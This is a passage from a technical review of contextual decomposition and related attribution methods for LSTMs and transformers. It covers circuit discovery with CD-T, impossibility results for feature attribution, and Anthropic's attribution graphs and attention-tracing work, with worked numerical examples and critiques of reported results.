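Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used CD differently, treating the fact that two words' own parts do not add up as information about the network. They measure this with the interdependence defined earlier, computed here from the LSTM's state at the later word.

In an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia text, words closer together in a sentence had higher interdependence. Among pairs the same distance apart, interdependence generally fell as the number of grammatical links separating the words increased. The LSTM thus seems to combine a word with its grammatical neighbours first.

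Saphra and Lopez used their artificial text, with its opening and closing symbols, to study how such combinations develop during training. Some models were trained on text in which each sequence between the two symbols also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere, enough to memorise it. These models learned the link between the opening and closing symbols sooner than the others, as measured by the CD score of the opening symbol alone. But their predictions also relied on the memorised sequence. The probability of the closing symbol rose with each symbol of the sequence that Saphra and Lopez added to the phrase, and interdependence grew throughout training. They conclude that LSTMs learn from the bottom up, using short familiar sequences as scaffolding for longer rules.

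They considered a simpler explanation for the faster learning, which is that a familiar sequence produces few errors of its own, so the training signal from the closing symbol has less competition. They used CD to show that the models also combine the symbols differently, so this conclusion depends on how CD divides credit. They acknowledged that words outside a phrase can influence the part CD assigns to the phrase. The subtraction test is another reason for caution, because the LSTM also had to remember an earlier symbol there, and CD's scores were unreliable.

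Dividing by the size of the pair's own contribution can also mislead. If two words contribute 1 and 0.9 and the pair contributes 2, the measure is 0.1/2 = 0.05. If they contribute 1 and −0.9 and the pair contributes 0.2, the mismatch is still 0.1, but the measure is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. For the same mismatch, words whose contributions have opposite signs therefore look more dependent on each other than words whose contributions have the same sign.

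### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied what a person can infer about a model from correct attribution scores. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and for which the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the models' scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP are two such methods. If the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are, no rule for inferring a model's behavior near the input from these scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

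Suppose two models each take a single feature $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The first outputs $x$. The second outputs $2x$ until $x$ reaches 1.5, then falls by 2 per unit, so its output peaks at 3 and is back down to 2 at the input. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 2 for each. Yet a small increase in the feature from the input raises the first output and lowers the second. A bank customer therefore could not tell from this score whether a slightly higher income would help.

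The theorem describes the worst case over a large class of models, so the scores may still be informative for the models that people train. It concerns questions about counterfactual behaviour, such as what happens after a small change, which features are spurious, or what a rejected applicant should do differently. Attribution scores can still answer other questions. In the example, the score of 2 correctly gives the change in output between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first. Running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs can then work better than a complex attribution method.

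A similar dispute concerns Shapley values and logical relevance. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient explanation that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were dropped. Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the reply that the two measure different things. It argues that Shapley values would then need some other meaning that does not mislead people, and doubts that one exists. For a fixed baseline, though, their definition does give them a limited meaning as an average change in output.

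The four-term difference also gives an exact result, but only for the interaction between two features with one input and one baseline. It does not measure the effect of smaller changes. CD's single-word scores do not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not apply to them. But CD's definition does not link a score to the output for a changed input either, so anyone using CD to predict how the output will change has to test it on changed inputs.

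## Contextual decomposition in models with attention, 2021 to 2026

The rules for gates and convolutions do not cover attention, which multiplies queries by keys, applies a softmax, and multiplies the resulting weights by values. Networks with attention usually also contain layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a whole vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. Each entry of the output therefore depends on every entry of the input. Jin and colleagues had already run CD on BERT in 2019, with poor results on phrases.

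Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, published contextual decomposition rules for the softmax and layer normalisation. They tested the rules on the SHA-RNN, an LSTM with a single attention layer added, because comparing it with an ordinary LSTM shows what the attention changes. A transformer differs from an LSTM in too many other ways for the same comparison to isolate the effect of attention.

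### Rules for softmax and layer normalisation

If the phrase contributes $\beta$ to a vector of attention scores and everything else contributes $\gamma$, the rule for the softmax is

$$\beta' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{softmax}(\beta).$$

The rule for layer normalisation (LN) is almost the same:

$$\beta' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta) - \delta, \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{LN}(\beta) + \delta,$$

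where $\delta$ is a learned constant that LN adds at the end, and which goes to the remainder. In both cases the own part is what the operation would output if it received only the phrase's contribution. ACD's rule for the ReLU works in the same way.

The idea works better for a ReLU than for these two operations. A ReLU returns zero when its input is zero, but softmax weights always add up to 1. Suppose the rest of the sentence contributes scores of 3 and 0 for two words, and the phrase adds nothing to either. The actual weights are 0.953 and 0.047. The rule still gives the phrase an own part of 0.5 for each word, which leaves remainders of 0.453 and −0.453.

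Layer normalisation causes a different problem, because it erases the size of its input. If the phrase contributes (0.1, −0.1) and the rest contributes (−3, 3), the normalised total is (−1, 1), ignoring the learned constants. Normalising the phrase's contribution separately gives (1, −1), which is as large as the whole output and opposite in direction, although the phrase supplied only a small fraction of the input. The phrase's normalised part would still be (1, −1) if its contribution were a thousand times larger. Dividing both parts by the spread of the whole vector would have kept them in proportion.

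### Subjects that favour the wrong verb

Kersten and colleagues trained a SHA-RNN and an LSTM on English Wikipedia text and another pair on Dutch. The LSTMs had the same design as the one Jumelet and colleagues studied. The test sentences again broke off before a verb. Kersten and colleagues used generalised CD to calculate how much the subject noun contributed to the singular and the plural form of the verb, and counted how often it contributed more to the correct form.

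The table compares these counts with the models' predictions. "Verb" is the percentage of sentences in which the model's full output favored the correct verb form, and "subject" is the percentage in which the part of the output attributed to the subject did. The that-clause sentences resemble "The boy thinks that the mothers at the car miss". In the rows shown here, both nouns other than the tested verb's subject are plural.

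| Sentence | Subject | SHA-RNN, verb | SHA-RNN, subject | LSTM, verb | LSTM, subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, simple | singular | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| English, simple | plural | 99.3 | 11.7 | 96.3 | 35.7 |
| English, that-clause | singular | 81.2 | 100.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 |
| English, that-clause | plural | 98.2 | 2.3 | 99.5 | 68.0 |
| Dutch, simple | singular | 92.1 | 77.8 | 99.2 | 65.4 |
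| Dutch, simple | plural | 94.0 | 25.9 | 94.4 | 58.6 |
| Dutch, that-clause | plural | 99.5 | 65.8 | 100.0 | 91.7 |

The English SHA-RNN chose the right verb after a plural subject in up to 99% of sentences, but the subject's own contribution favoured the right verb in as few as 2%. This contribution favoured the singular verb almost regardless of the noun, so it was nearly always right after singular subjects.

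Kersten and colleagues left the cause to future work. They considered a default to the singular, like the one Jumelet and colleagues had found, but doubted it because their models predicted both singular and plural forms well. That is a weak reason for doubt, because the LSTM in the earlier study had a default even though it was right in all the simple sentences, singular and plural.

In the simple English sentences, such as "The boys greet", only the noun carries information about number, so the SHA-RNN must be using the noun to get 94% of the singular sentences and 99% of the plural ones right. The low scores therefore cannot mean that it ignores the subject. Either the number information went into the remainder, or it is in the own part but too weak to outweigh that part's constant preference for the singular. Comparing the own parts of "boy" and "boys" would help to distinguish these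 two cases. If "boys" favours "greets" less than "boy" does, the own part does contain number information, but its sign is misleading unless one allows for the preference for the singular.

The new rules may have worsened the results, particularly the rule for layer normalisation, which can turn a small leftover into a large own part. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because the LSTM has no attention layer and its plural subjects still favoured the right verb in only 35.7% of the simple English sentences, compared with 100% in Jumelet and colleagues' LSTM. Two networks of the same design can evidently give very different CD scores on the same kind of sentence while predicting about equally well.

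### Attention in CD-T

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024; final version at ICLR 2025) extended the method to full transformers and used it to find circuits, which was a new purpose. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task by itself. In this version of the method, called CD-T, the components are attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the tests, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

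CD-T starts by splitting the head's input into an own part and a remainder. Queries, keys and values are weighted sums of that input, so each splits under the rule that Singh and colleagues introduced for images, which divides the bias in proportion to the two parts. With $q$, $k$ and $v$ for query, key and value and $d_k$ for the length of a key, the own parts of the scores, the weights and the head's output are

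$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_{\text{score}} &= \beta_k^{\top}\beta_q / \sqrt{d_k}\\
\beta_{\text{weight}} &= \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}})\\
\beta_{\text{out}} &= \beta_{\text{weight}}\,\beta_v .
\end{aligned}
$$

At each stage, the remainder is the actual value minus the own part. In models that process text from left to right, a mask also blocks attention to later words. The layer then applies one more weighted sum to both parts to produce its output.

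Both multiplications follow the 2018 principle. Multiplying a query by a key gives four terms, and only $\beta_k^{\top}\beta_q$ goes to the own part. Multiplying the attention weights by the values also gives four terms, and only $\beta_{\text{weight}}\beta_v$ goes to the own part. The softmax rule is the one Kersten and colleagues used. The paper's equations do not define the method completely, because they include no rule for layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies to the input of every attention layer.

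In an earlier version, titled *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) split only the values and multiplied both parts by the actual attention weights. They wrote that the weights could also be split, but that leaving them whole was easier and gave reliable results. The final version splits the weights but does not compare the two approaches.

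### Searching for a circuit

In the 2018 method the own part began with chosen words. CD-T can begin at any component. To measure the effect of a head $s$ on input $x$, it splits the head's activation $a_x(s)$ into

$$\beta_s = a_x(s) - \mu(s), \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the head's average activation over a set of comparison inputs. The own part is thus whatever this input changed in the head, and the average takes the place of the baseline. CD-T then passes both parts forward to a set of targets $T$ and computes the relevance

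$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t\in T}\frac{\lVert\beta_t\rVert_1}{\lVert\gamma_t\rVert_1},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the target is the model's output, the task's own measure usually replaces this ratio, for example the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer.

The search works backwards from the output.

1. Take the output as the target.
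2. Compute the relevance of every head that comes before the target.
3. Add the heads with the highest relevance to the circuit.
4. Remove any head whose removal improves the circuit's score on the task, and repeat until no removal helps.
5. Stop if the circuit performs about as well as the full model, or no better than in the previous round. Otherwise make the newly selected heads the targets and return to step 2.

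Measuring one head takes about as much computation as one run of the model. Several adjustments keep the search stable. Scores differ in size from layer to layer, so Hsu and colleagues divide each score by the average for its layer. The two parts of the decomposition can also grow very large while cancelling each other, so where they have opposite signs, the program sets one to zero and the other to their sum. For example, 2 and −3 become either 0 and −1 or −1 and 0. This preserves the total but hides that the head's contribution opposed that of the rest of the network.

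### Heads that only steer attention

Some heads matter because they change where a later head attends, but the equations do not count this effect as part of the head's contribution. If a head affects a later head's query but not its values, $\beta_v$ is zero, so $\beta_{\text{out}}$ is zero too, whatever the weights are, and the whole effect is assigned to the remainder. The same holds for a head that acts only through the keys. Hsu and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their last equation.

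A small example shows how much can disappear. A target head attends to two positions with the values 10 and 0. Head A supplies its query, and head B supplies its keys and values. This gives scores of 3 and 0, so the weights are 0.953 and 0.047 and the output is 9.53. Without A, both scores are 0, the weights are equal and the output is 5. For each head, the table shows the effect of replacing it with zero alongside its own part under both versions of CD-T, ignoring biases.

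| Source | Effect of removal | Weights left whole | Weights split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (query) | 4.53 | 0 | 0 |
| B (keys and values) | 9.53 | 9.53 | 5 |
| A and B | 9.53 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

Both versions give A a score of 0, but they score B differently. If the attention weights are not split, B receives the full output of 9.53, much as signal-takes-all assigned the entire gated product to "good". If the weights are split, B receives 5, its contribution under equal attention. The interaction score is then 9.53 − 0 − 5 = 4.53, which equals the effect A has on the output by changing the attention weights.

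So the final version keeps the information, and scoring A and B together would reveal it. But the search scores heads one at a time and never computes the interaction. Equal attention also becomes a worse approximation as texts get longer. If B supplied the value at one of fifteen positions, and nothing from B reached the query, B's own part would be a fifteenth of that value, even if the target head attended only to that position.

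Hsu and colleagues nevertheless recovered some heads of this kind. Their main task is indirect object identification, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small by hand in 2023. In their account, "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, and "S-inhibition" heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers don't attend to the repeated name. With the name movers as targets, CD-T gave high relevance to three of the S-inhibition heads and to some other heads.

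This does not show that CD-T measured the steering. The S-inhibition heads write at the last position of the sentence, and no earlier position can read from it. Their own part can enter a name mover's output only through the value at that last position. This value is multiplied by a weight that the softmax rule keeps close to what equal attention would give, unless the own part's score there is large. The relevance must have come through this route, which is not the one Wang and colleagues describe. A head that writes strongly into the network may affect the values as well as the queries.

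Using the queries as targets would partly avoid the problem, since a steering head does have its own part in them. Hsu and colleagues tried queries, keys and values as targets and found the results qualitatively similar. But the size of a change in the query does not measure how far the attention shifted.

The recovery also relied on prior knowledge of the circuit, because for this part of the analysis Hsu and colleagues departed from the automatic search and partly followed Wang and colleagues in choosing which positions to examine. The agreement was looser further back in the circuit. CD-T missed one known head, proposed another in its place, and gave one early head so much relevance that it obscured others with the same function.

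### Results on three tasks

Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T with two automatic methods on three tasks for which researchers had found circuits by hand. ACDC removes connections one by one, rerunning the model each time to check whether the behaviour survives. Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed the other method, edge attribution patching (EAP), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these removals at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. For this comparison, Hsu and colleagues applied both methods to whole attention heads instead of connections.

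The other two tasks, besides indirect objects, were greater-than and docstring completion. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer numbers above 32. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without feed-forward layers predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function. This model is right only 60% to 65% of the time, so the analysis used only the inputs it got right.

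One measure was the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a method ranks a head from the circuit found by hand above one outside it. CD-T averaged 97% and took seconds. EAP was about as fast but slightly less accurate on two of the tasks, while ACDC often took hours and was never more accurate. Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's higher accuracy to heads the other methods tend to miss, such as backup name movers and "negative" name movers, which lower the score of the right name. Both kinds write directly to the output, so the loss of steering effects does not affect them.

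The hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, so they also measured faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the score on the task, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with all heads replaced by their averages. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Hsu and colleagues added heads in order of importance and found that CD-T reached 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks. Hand-found circuits did better than either method at the same size.

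On the greater-than task, the CD-T circuit contained 5.5% of the heads and scored 0.761, compared with 0.817 for the full model and 0.768 for the heads found by hand. (The score is a difference between two probabilities, so the −2.095 that the paper lists for all heads ablated is impossible. It is probably a copying error, since the same number appears in the docstring results.) On the docstring task, the CD-T circuit was right 57% of the time, compared with 54% for the original hand-found circuit and 66% for that circuit with three more heads.

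Each CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model. Since the CD-T circuits contained only 0.4% to 31.3% of the model, this rules out luck. The abstract overstates the result by describing the CD-T circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones.

EAP is a weaker baseline than it may seem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured circuits that kept 5% of a model's connections. In 17 of 59 cases, the EAP circuit had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the data used to find it. EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path as integrated gradients do, stayed above 0.3 in all 69 cases, with a median of 0.90. Hsu and colleagues had left EAP-IG out of their comparison because earlier work found it slower than EAP and about as good on the tasks they used.

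The earlier version of the paper contains the only test on a practical problem. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to read a cancer grade from pathology reports, and compared CD-T with path patching, which measures one component's effect on another by rerunning the model. CD-T took about half the time. Its circuit recovered 46.0% of the full model's logit for the right class, compared with 41.9% for path patching's circuit and about 1% for random circuits. But the CD-T circuit had 30 heads and the path patching circuit had 18, so size alone may explain the difference between them.

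That version also used CD-T for the older purpose of scoring words and phrases. Eleven graduate students tried to pick the better of two models from explanations of the models' predictions. They did better with CD-T than with SHAP on both datasets, but on news articles they did better still with integrated gradients.

### The limits of the search

Hsu and colleagues name three limits. One is that the relevance ratio ignores signs, so a head that works against the right answer can have a high value. They present this partly as an advantage, because it lets CD-T find the negative name movers. The pruning step, as printed, takes away some of that advantage because it removes any head whose removal raises the task score, and removing a negative head would tend to raise it.

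The circuits also contain only attention heads. The GPT-2 experiments kept all twelve feed-forward layers, so a faithful circuit there means a few heads plus all of those layers. The search needs tuning, especially of the number of heads selected in each round, and Hsu and colleagues could not find a rule that worked in every case.

The choice of average is another difficulty. In all three tasks, $\mu(s)$ came from specially constructed text, although CD-T needs no manually crafted examples according to the abstract. For indirect objects, this text was a set of sentences with random names. With an average over ordinary text, the head's own part would include everything unusual about the sentence, even features unrelated to the names.

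### A signed version for ordinary text

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) raise two of these objections in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* and try to answer them. They look for the heads that Llama 3.2 uses to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, a task with no natural counterpart to "the same sentence with random names". They average over 75 ordinary examples, with equal numbers of each label so that the average favours none of them.

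They also replace the unsigned ratio with a projection. If $W_U(y)$ is the vector by which the model computes the logit of label $y$, and $y_c$ is the correct label, then

$$R(s,t) = \frac{\beta_t\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert_2}, \qquad v = W_U(y_c) - \text{average of } W_U(y) \text{ over the other labels}.$$

A head now scores high only if its contribution points towards the correct label. This works well for heads that write the answer, but less well for earlier heads, which may send a later head a signal that looks nothing like a label. It also does not recover the steering effects, because when a head's own part is zero, its projection is zero too.

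The table shows results on Indonesian text with only the selected heads active, and with only those heads switched off. Switched-off heads were set to their average values. The circuits contained about 63 of 512 heads in the smaller model and 53 of 672 in the larger, and the random sets were the same size.

| Model | Heads | Accuracy kept with only these heads | Accuracy lost without them |
|---|---|---|---|
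| Llama 3.2, 1B | Circuit | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Random, outside the circuit | 43.0% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Circuit | 73.4% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Random, outside the circuit | 37.9% | 4.3% |

The selected heads clearly matter, but their advantage over the random sets is not due to CD-T alone. After the search, Nur'aini and colleagues pruned the circuit by repeatedly dropping heads to improve a weighted sum of these same two measures, but they did not prune the random sets. Pruning a random set of heads in the same way would show how much the CD-T scores contribute.

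Nur'aini and colleagues then fine-tuned only the circuit's heads and the normalisation layers on up to 100 examples from each of four related languages. In the smaller model, average accuracy on the new languages was 54.4%, compared with 55.3% when they trained every parameter and 53.6% when they trained random heads outside the circuit. The model's score on topic classification fell to 12.2% when they trained every parameter, but was 69.3% with the circuit and 64.3% with random heads. In the larger model, random heads scored slightly higher on topics than the circuit, at 70.3% compared with 68.5%. The models seem to keep their ability to classify topics mostly because few parameters are trained, and the choice of parameters seems to matter less.

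### An outside comparison

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, ran six circuit-finding methods on the indirect object task, including CD-T, which they implemented themselves. In the table, "patched" means that components outside the circuit were given their values from an altered sentence, and "zeroed" means that they were set to zero. A faithfulness of 1 again matches the full model. The next column gives the share of 15 well-known heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit that each method ranked among its top 15 components. EAP-GP is another variant of EAP, and IBCircuit trains a mask over the components.

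| Method | Faithfulness, patched | Faithfulness, zeroed | Known heads found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 63 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 |

CD-T was the fastest method and its circuit was faithful, but its top 15 components included none of the known heads. Much of the apparent conflict with the 97% that Hsu and colleagues reported comes from a difference in which components were ranked. Seth and colleagues ranked feed-forward layers alongside heads, and CD-T put all twelve of those layers in its top 15. Hsu and colleagues did not rank those layers and always kept them. An unsigned measure of size may well favour feed-forward layers, because they write large vectors whatever the task.

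The three remaining places went to attention heads outside the known circuit. This is harder to explain, because a ranking that is right 97% of the time should have started with heads inside it. The implementations may differ in their averages, treatment of layer normalisation or scaling between layers. Running the original program with feed-forward layers included would show whether the method or the new code is responsible.

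The high faithfulness is also less impressive than it looks, because the circuits Seth and colleagues tested keep about 70% of the model's components. In a companion test, a random circuit of the same size scored nearly half as well as the one from EAP-IG.

Seth and colleagues also used the scores to decide which 30% of Llama 3.2 3B to delete. The model kept 98.6% of its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions with IBCircuit's scores and 86.6% with EAP's. It kept 50.2% with CD-T's, slightly less than the 51.9% it kept after random deletion. These results come from one run of one model on one task. Hsu and colleagues' equations also do not cover the Llama models' gated feed-forward layers or their way of encoding position. Seth and colleagues used their own rules for both, which they describe as approximations.

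## Freezing, sharing or keeping the product in attention and gated layers, 2024 to 2026

CD-T splits every product in a transformer into an own part and a remainder. Most other methods for transformers handle products in one of three ways. Freezing fixes one factor at its value on the current input and gives the other factor all the credit. Sharing divides the credit between the factors. Keeping leaves the product whole and reports it as a joint effect. For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), freezing $x_1$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$, sharing gives 3 to each, and keeping gives 6 to the pair.

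Which method to use depends on the question. Freezing attention shows which earlier words supplied the content of a prediction, given where the model attended. Sharing the product gives each word one score that includes some of its influence on attention. Keeping the product shows which quantities must occur together.

### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) freeze attention to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps behind a single prediction of a language model. They first train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these units respond to a recognisable concept. Anthropic calls the units features, but this report calls them "learned features" because they are internal to the model.

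Transcoders imitate feed-forward layers imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

For a single prompt, three adjustments make the match exact. Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as constants, freeze every attention weight at its actual value, and freeze the number by which each normalisation step divides. The only nonlinear step left is the activation function of each learned feature. The input to learned feature $t$ is then an exact sum,

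$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$, including those through frozen attention heads. The nodes are learned features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. Each term of the sum is an edge in the graph.

Freezing the divisor avoids CD's problem with layer normalisation, where a phrase's small contribution of (0.1, −0.1) became (1, −1). Dividing by the spread of the whole vector, 2.9, gives (0.03, −0.03) instead.

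Freezing the attention weights leaves out any effect a component has through those weights. In the earlier example of a target head with scores of 3 and 0, head A supplied only the query, and removing it lowered the output from 9.53 to 5. The frozen calculation attributes the whole output to head B and predicts that removing A would change nothing.

The graph is therefore exact only for the unchanged prompt. Ameisen and colleagues note that the adjusted model can produce the same outputs as the original model through different mechanisms, so they test their graphs by changing the activations of learned features in the original model. The effects generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

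In one of Ameisen and colleagues' own examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Their graph traces each letter to the word it stands for, but "National" has almost no influence in it. They suspect that "National" works mainly by changing where the model attends, which the method does not explain. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used a strictly linear graph for the content that moves between positions and analyzed attention separately.

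### Attention scores as sums of pairs

Anthropic's repair came four months after the graphs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, concede that for many prompts the missing information about attention makes the graphs useless. Their remedy uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors. If $a_i$ are the activations of the learned features at the query position, $b_j$ those at the key position, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ the directions in which these features write, multiplying out gives

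$$\text{score} = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\; d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j + \text{terms with biases and errors},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of learned features, one on each side. This method keeps the product where the attribution graph had frozen it.

The decomposition is exact for the score but not for the head's output. Suppose the score of 3 in the example comes from two pairs, worth 2 and 1. Removing the first pair lowers the output from 9.53 to 7.31, and removing the second lowers it from 9.53 to 8.81. These drops total about 2.9, but removing both pairs lowers the output by 4.53 because the softmax introduces another interaction. The attention a position receives also depends on the scores of other positions. A position with a score of 3 receives 95% of the attention if the only other position scores 0, but half if the other also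 scores 3. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs at every position, including those that reduce attention to it, but they still have to look by hand for the other positions that matter.

They also needed to know which heads to examine. Between two distant layers, the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by extracting learned features after every layer, so that an edge crosses only one attention layer. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from $s$ to $t$ is then

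$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(d_t^{\top}O_hV_h\,d_s\big)\cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s,p_t),$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the two positions. The price is that edges through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, and may hold only for the particular prompt.

Their examples come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction but did not explain why the model attended to that word. The pairs show that the relevant heads combine two rules of thumb, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

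That experiment required changing 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, later heads make up for it. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many changes.

When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", two pairs of features contribute to the attention score. "Mary" on the query side matches "word after Mary" on the key side, and "name of aunt or uncle" matches itself. The cross-terms between these pairs are weak.

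For the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", the heads that turn "small" into "large" respond to "opposite" features on the query side. Suppressing these features made the model predict synonyms of "petit". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attend to the option that carries "correct answer" features. Reconstruction errors obscure how the model computed those features.

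The clearest interaction appears when the model answers yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does when it doesn't. "Banana" and "yellow" together raise the first set's attention scores and lower the second's, while "banana" and "red" do the opposite. A separate score for "banana" could not express this, because the sign of its effect depends on the colour. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

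Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare. They found no clear sign of this two-step process there or in "18+5=23?", where a feature for numbers five apart interacted with the "5". The same heads took part in both tasks.

The interventions are good evidence for these mechanisms, but the examples are case studies, with no estimate of how often the method explains an arbitrary prompt. The method also misses some of the effect of word order, because many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, and the learned features do not capture this rotation.

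In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend where it does. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs into rules of the form "if *a* comes somewhere before *b*, this output feature becomes more likely". In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) move from single prompts to a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across the full range of its data.

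### The AttnLRP rules

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend relevance propagation to every step of attention by sharing. They generalise the equal-shares rule, so that each of $N$ factors receives $1/N$ of a product's relevance. The output of an attention head is a sum of such products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the values. The rule first divides the relevance $R_{jp}$ among the terms of the sum in proportion to their values, and then halves each term's share:

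$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\epsilon}\,R_{jp} .$$

The formula for $V_{ip}$ is the same with a sum over $j$. Without the 2, the total relevance would double at every such product.

The weight's half then has to pass back through the softmax. If $x_i$ is a score and $s_i$ the weight it produces, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big).$$

This rule comes from a first-order approximation at the actual scores, and a hidden bias absorbs whatever the approximation misses. Achtibat and colleagues defend the bias by noting that a softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when every score is zero. The score is itself a product of the query and the key, so each receives half of the score's relevance.

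The table applies these rules to the head with the output 9.53.

| Source | Effect of removal | Frozen weights | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (query) | 4.53 | 0 | 0.34 |
| B (keys and values) | 9.53 | 9.53 | 5.10 |
| Hidden bias | – | 0 | 4.09 |

Sharing gives A some credit, but very little compared with its effect, because a softmax is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1. If A and B produced a score of 10 instead of 3, removing A would lower the output by 5.00, yet A would receive only 0.001. A query gets less credit the more sharply it focuses attention. Achtibat and colleagues note that the slope vanishes in this way, and that the relevance then reaches the input through the values, much as it does with frozen weights.

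Their normalisation rule also amounts to freezing the divisor. A linear approximation at the actual input would have left at least 99% of the relevance in the bias.

### Comparisons of sharing and freezing

Achtibat and colleagues compared freezing with sharing. They started with a version of relevance propagation that Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, which freezes attention weights, and extended it to freeze gates and routing weights too. Routing occurs in Mixtral 8x7b, which sends each token to several feed-forward layers and weights their outputs with a softmax. Achtibat and colleagues then switched one kind of layer at a time from freezing to sharing.

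For Llama 2, they replaced tokens with zeros, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two output curves. For the other models, they counted how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a text. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Layers that share credit | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
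|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
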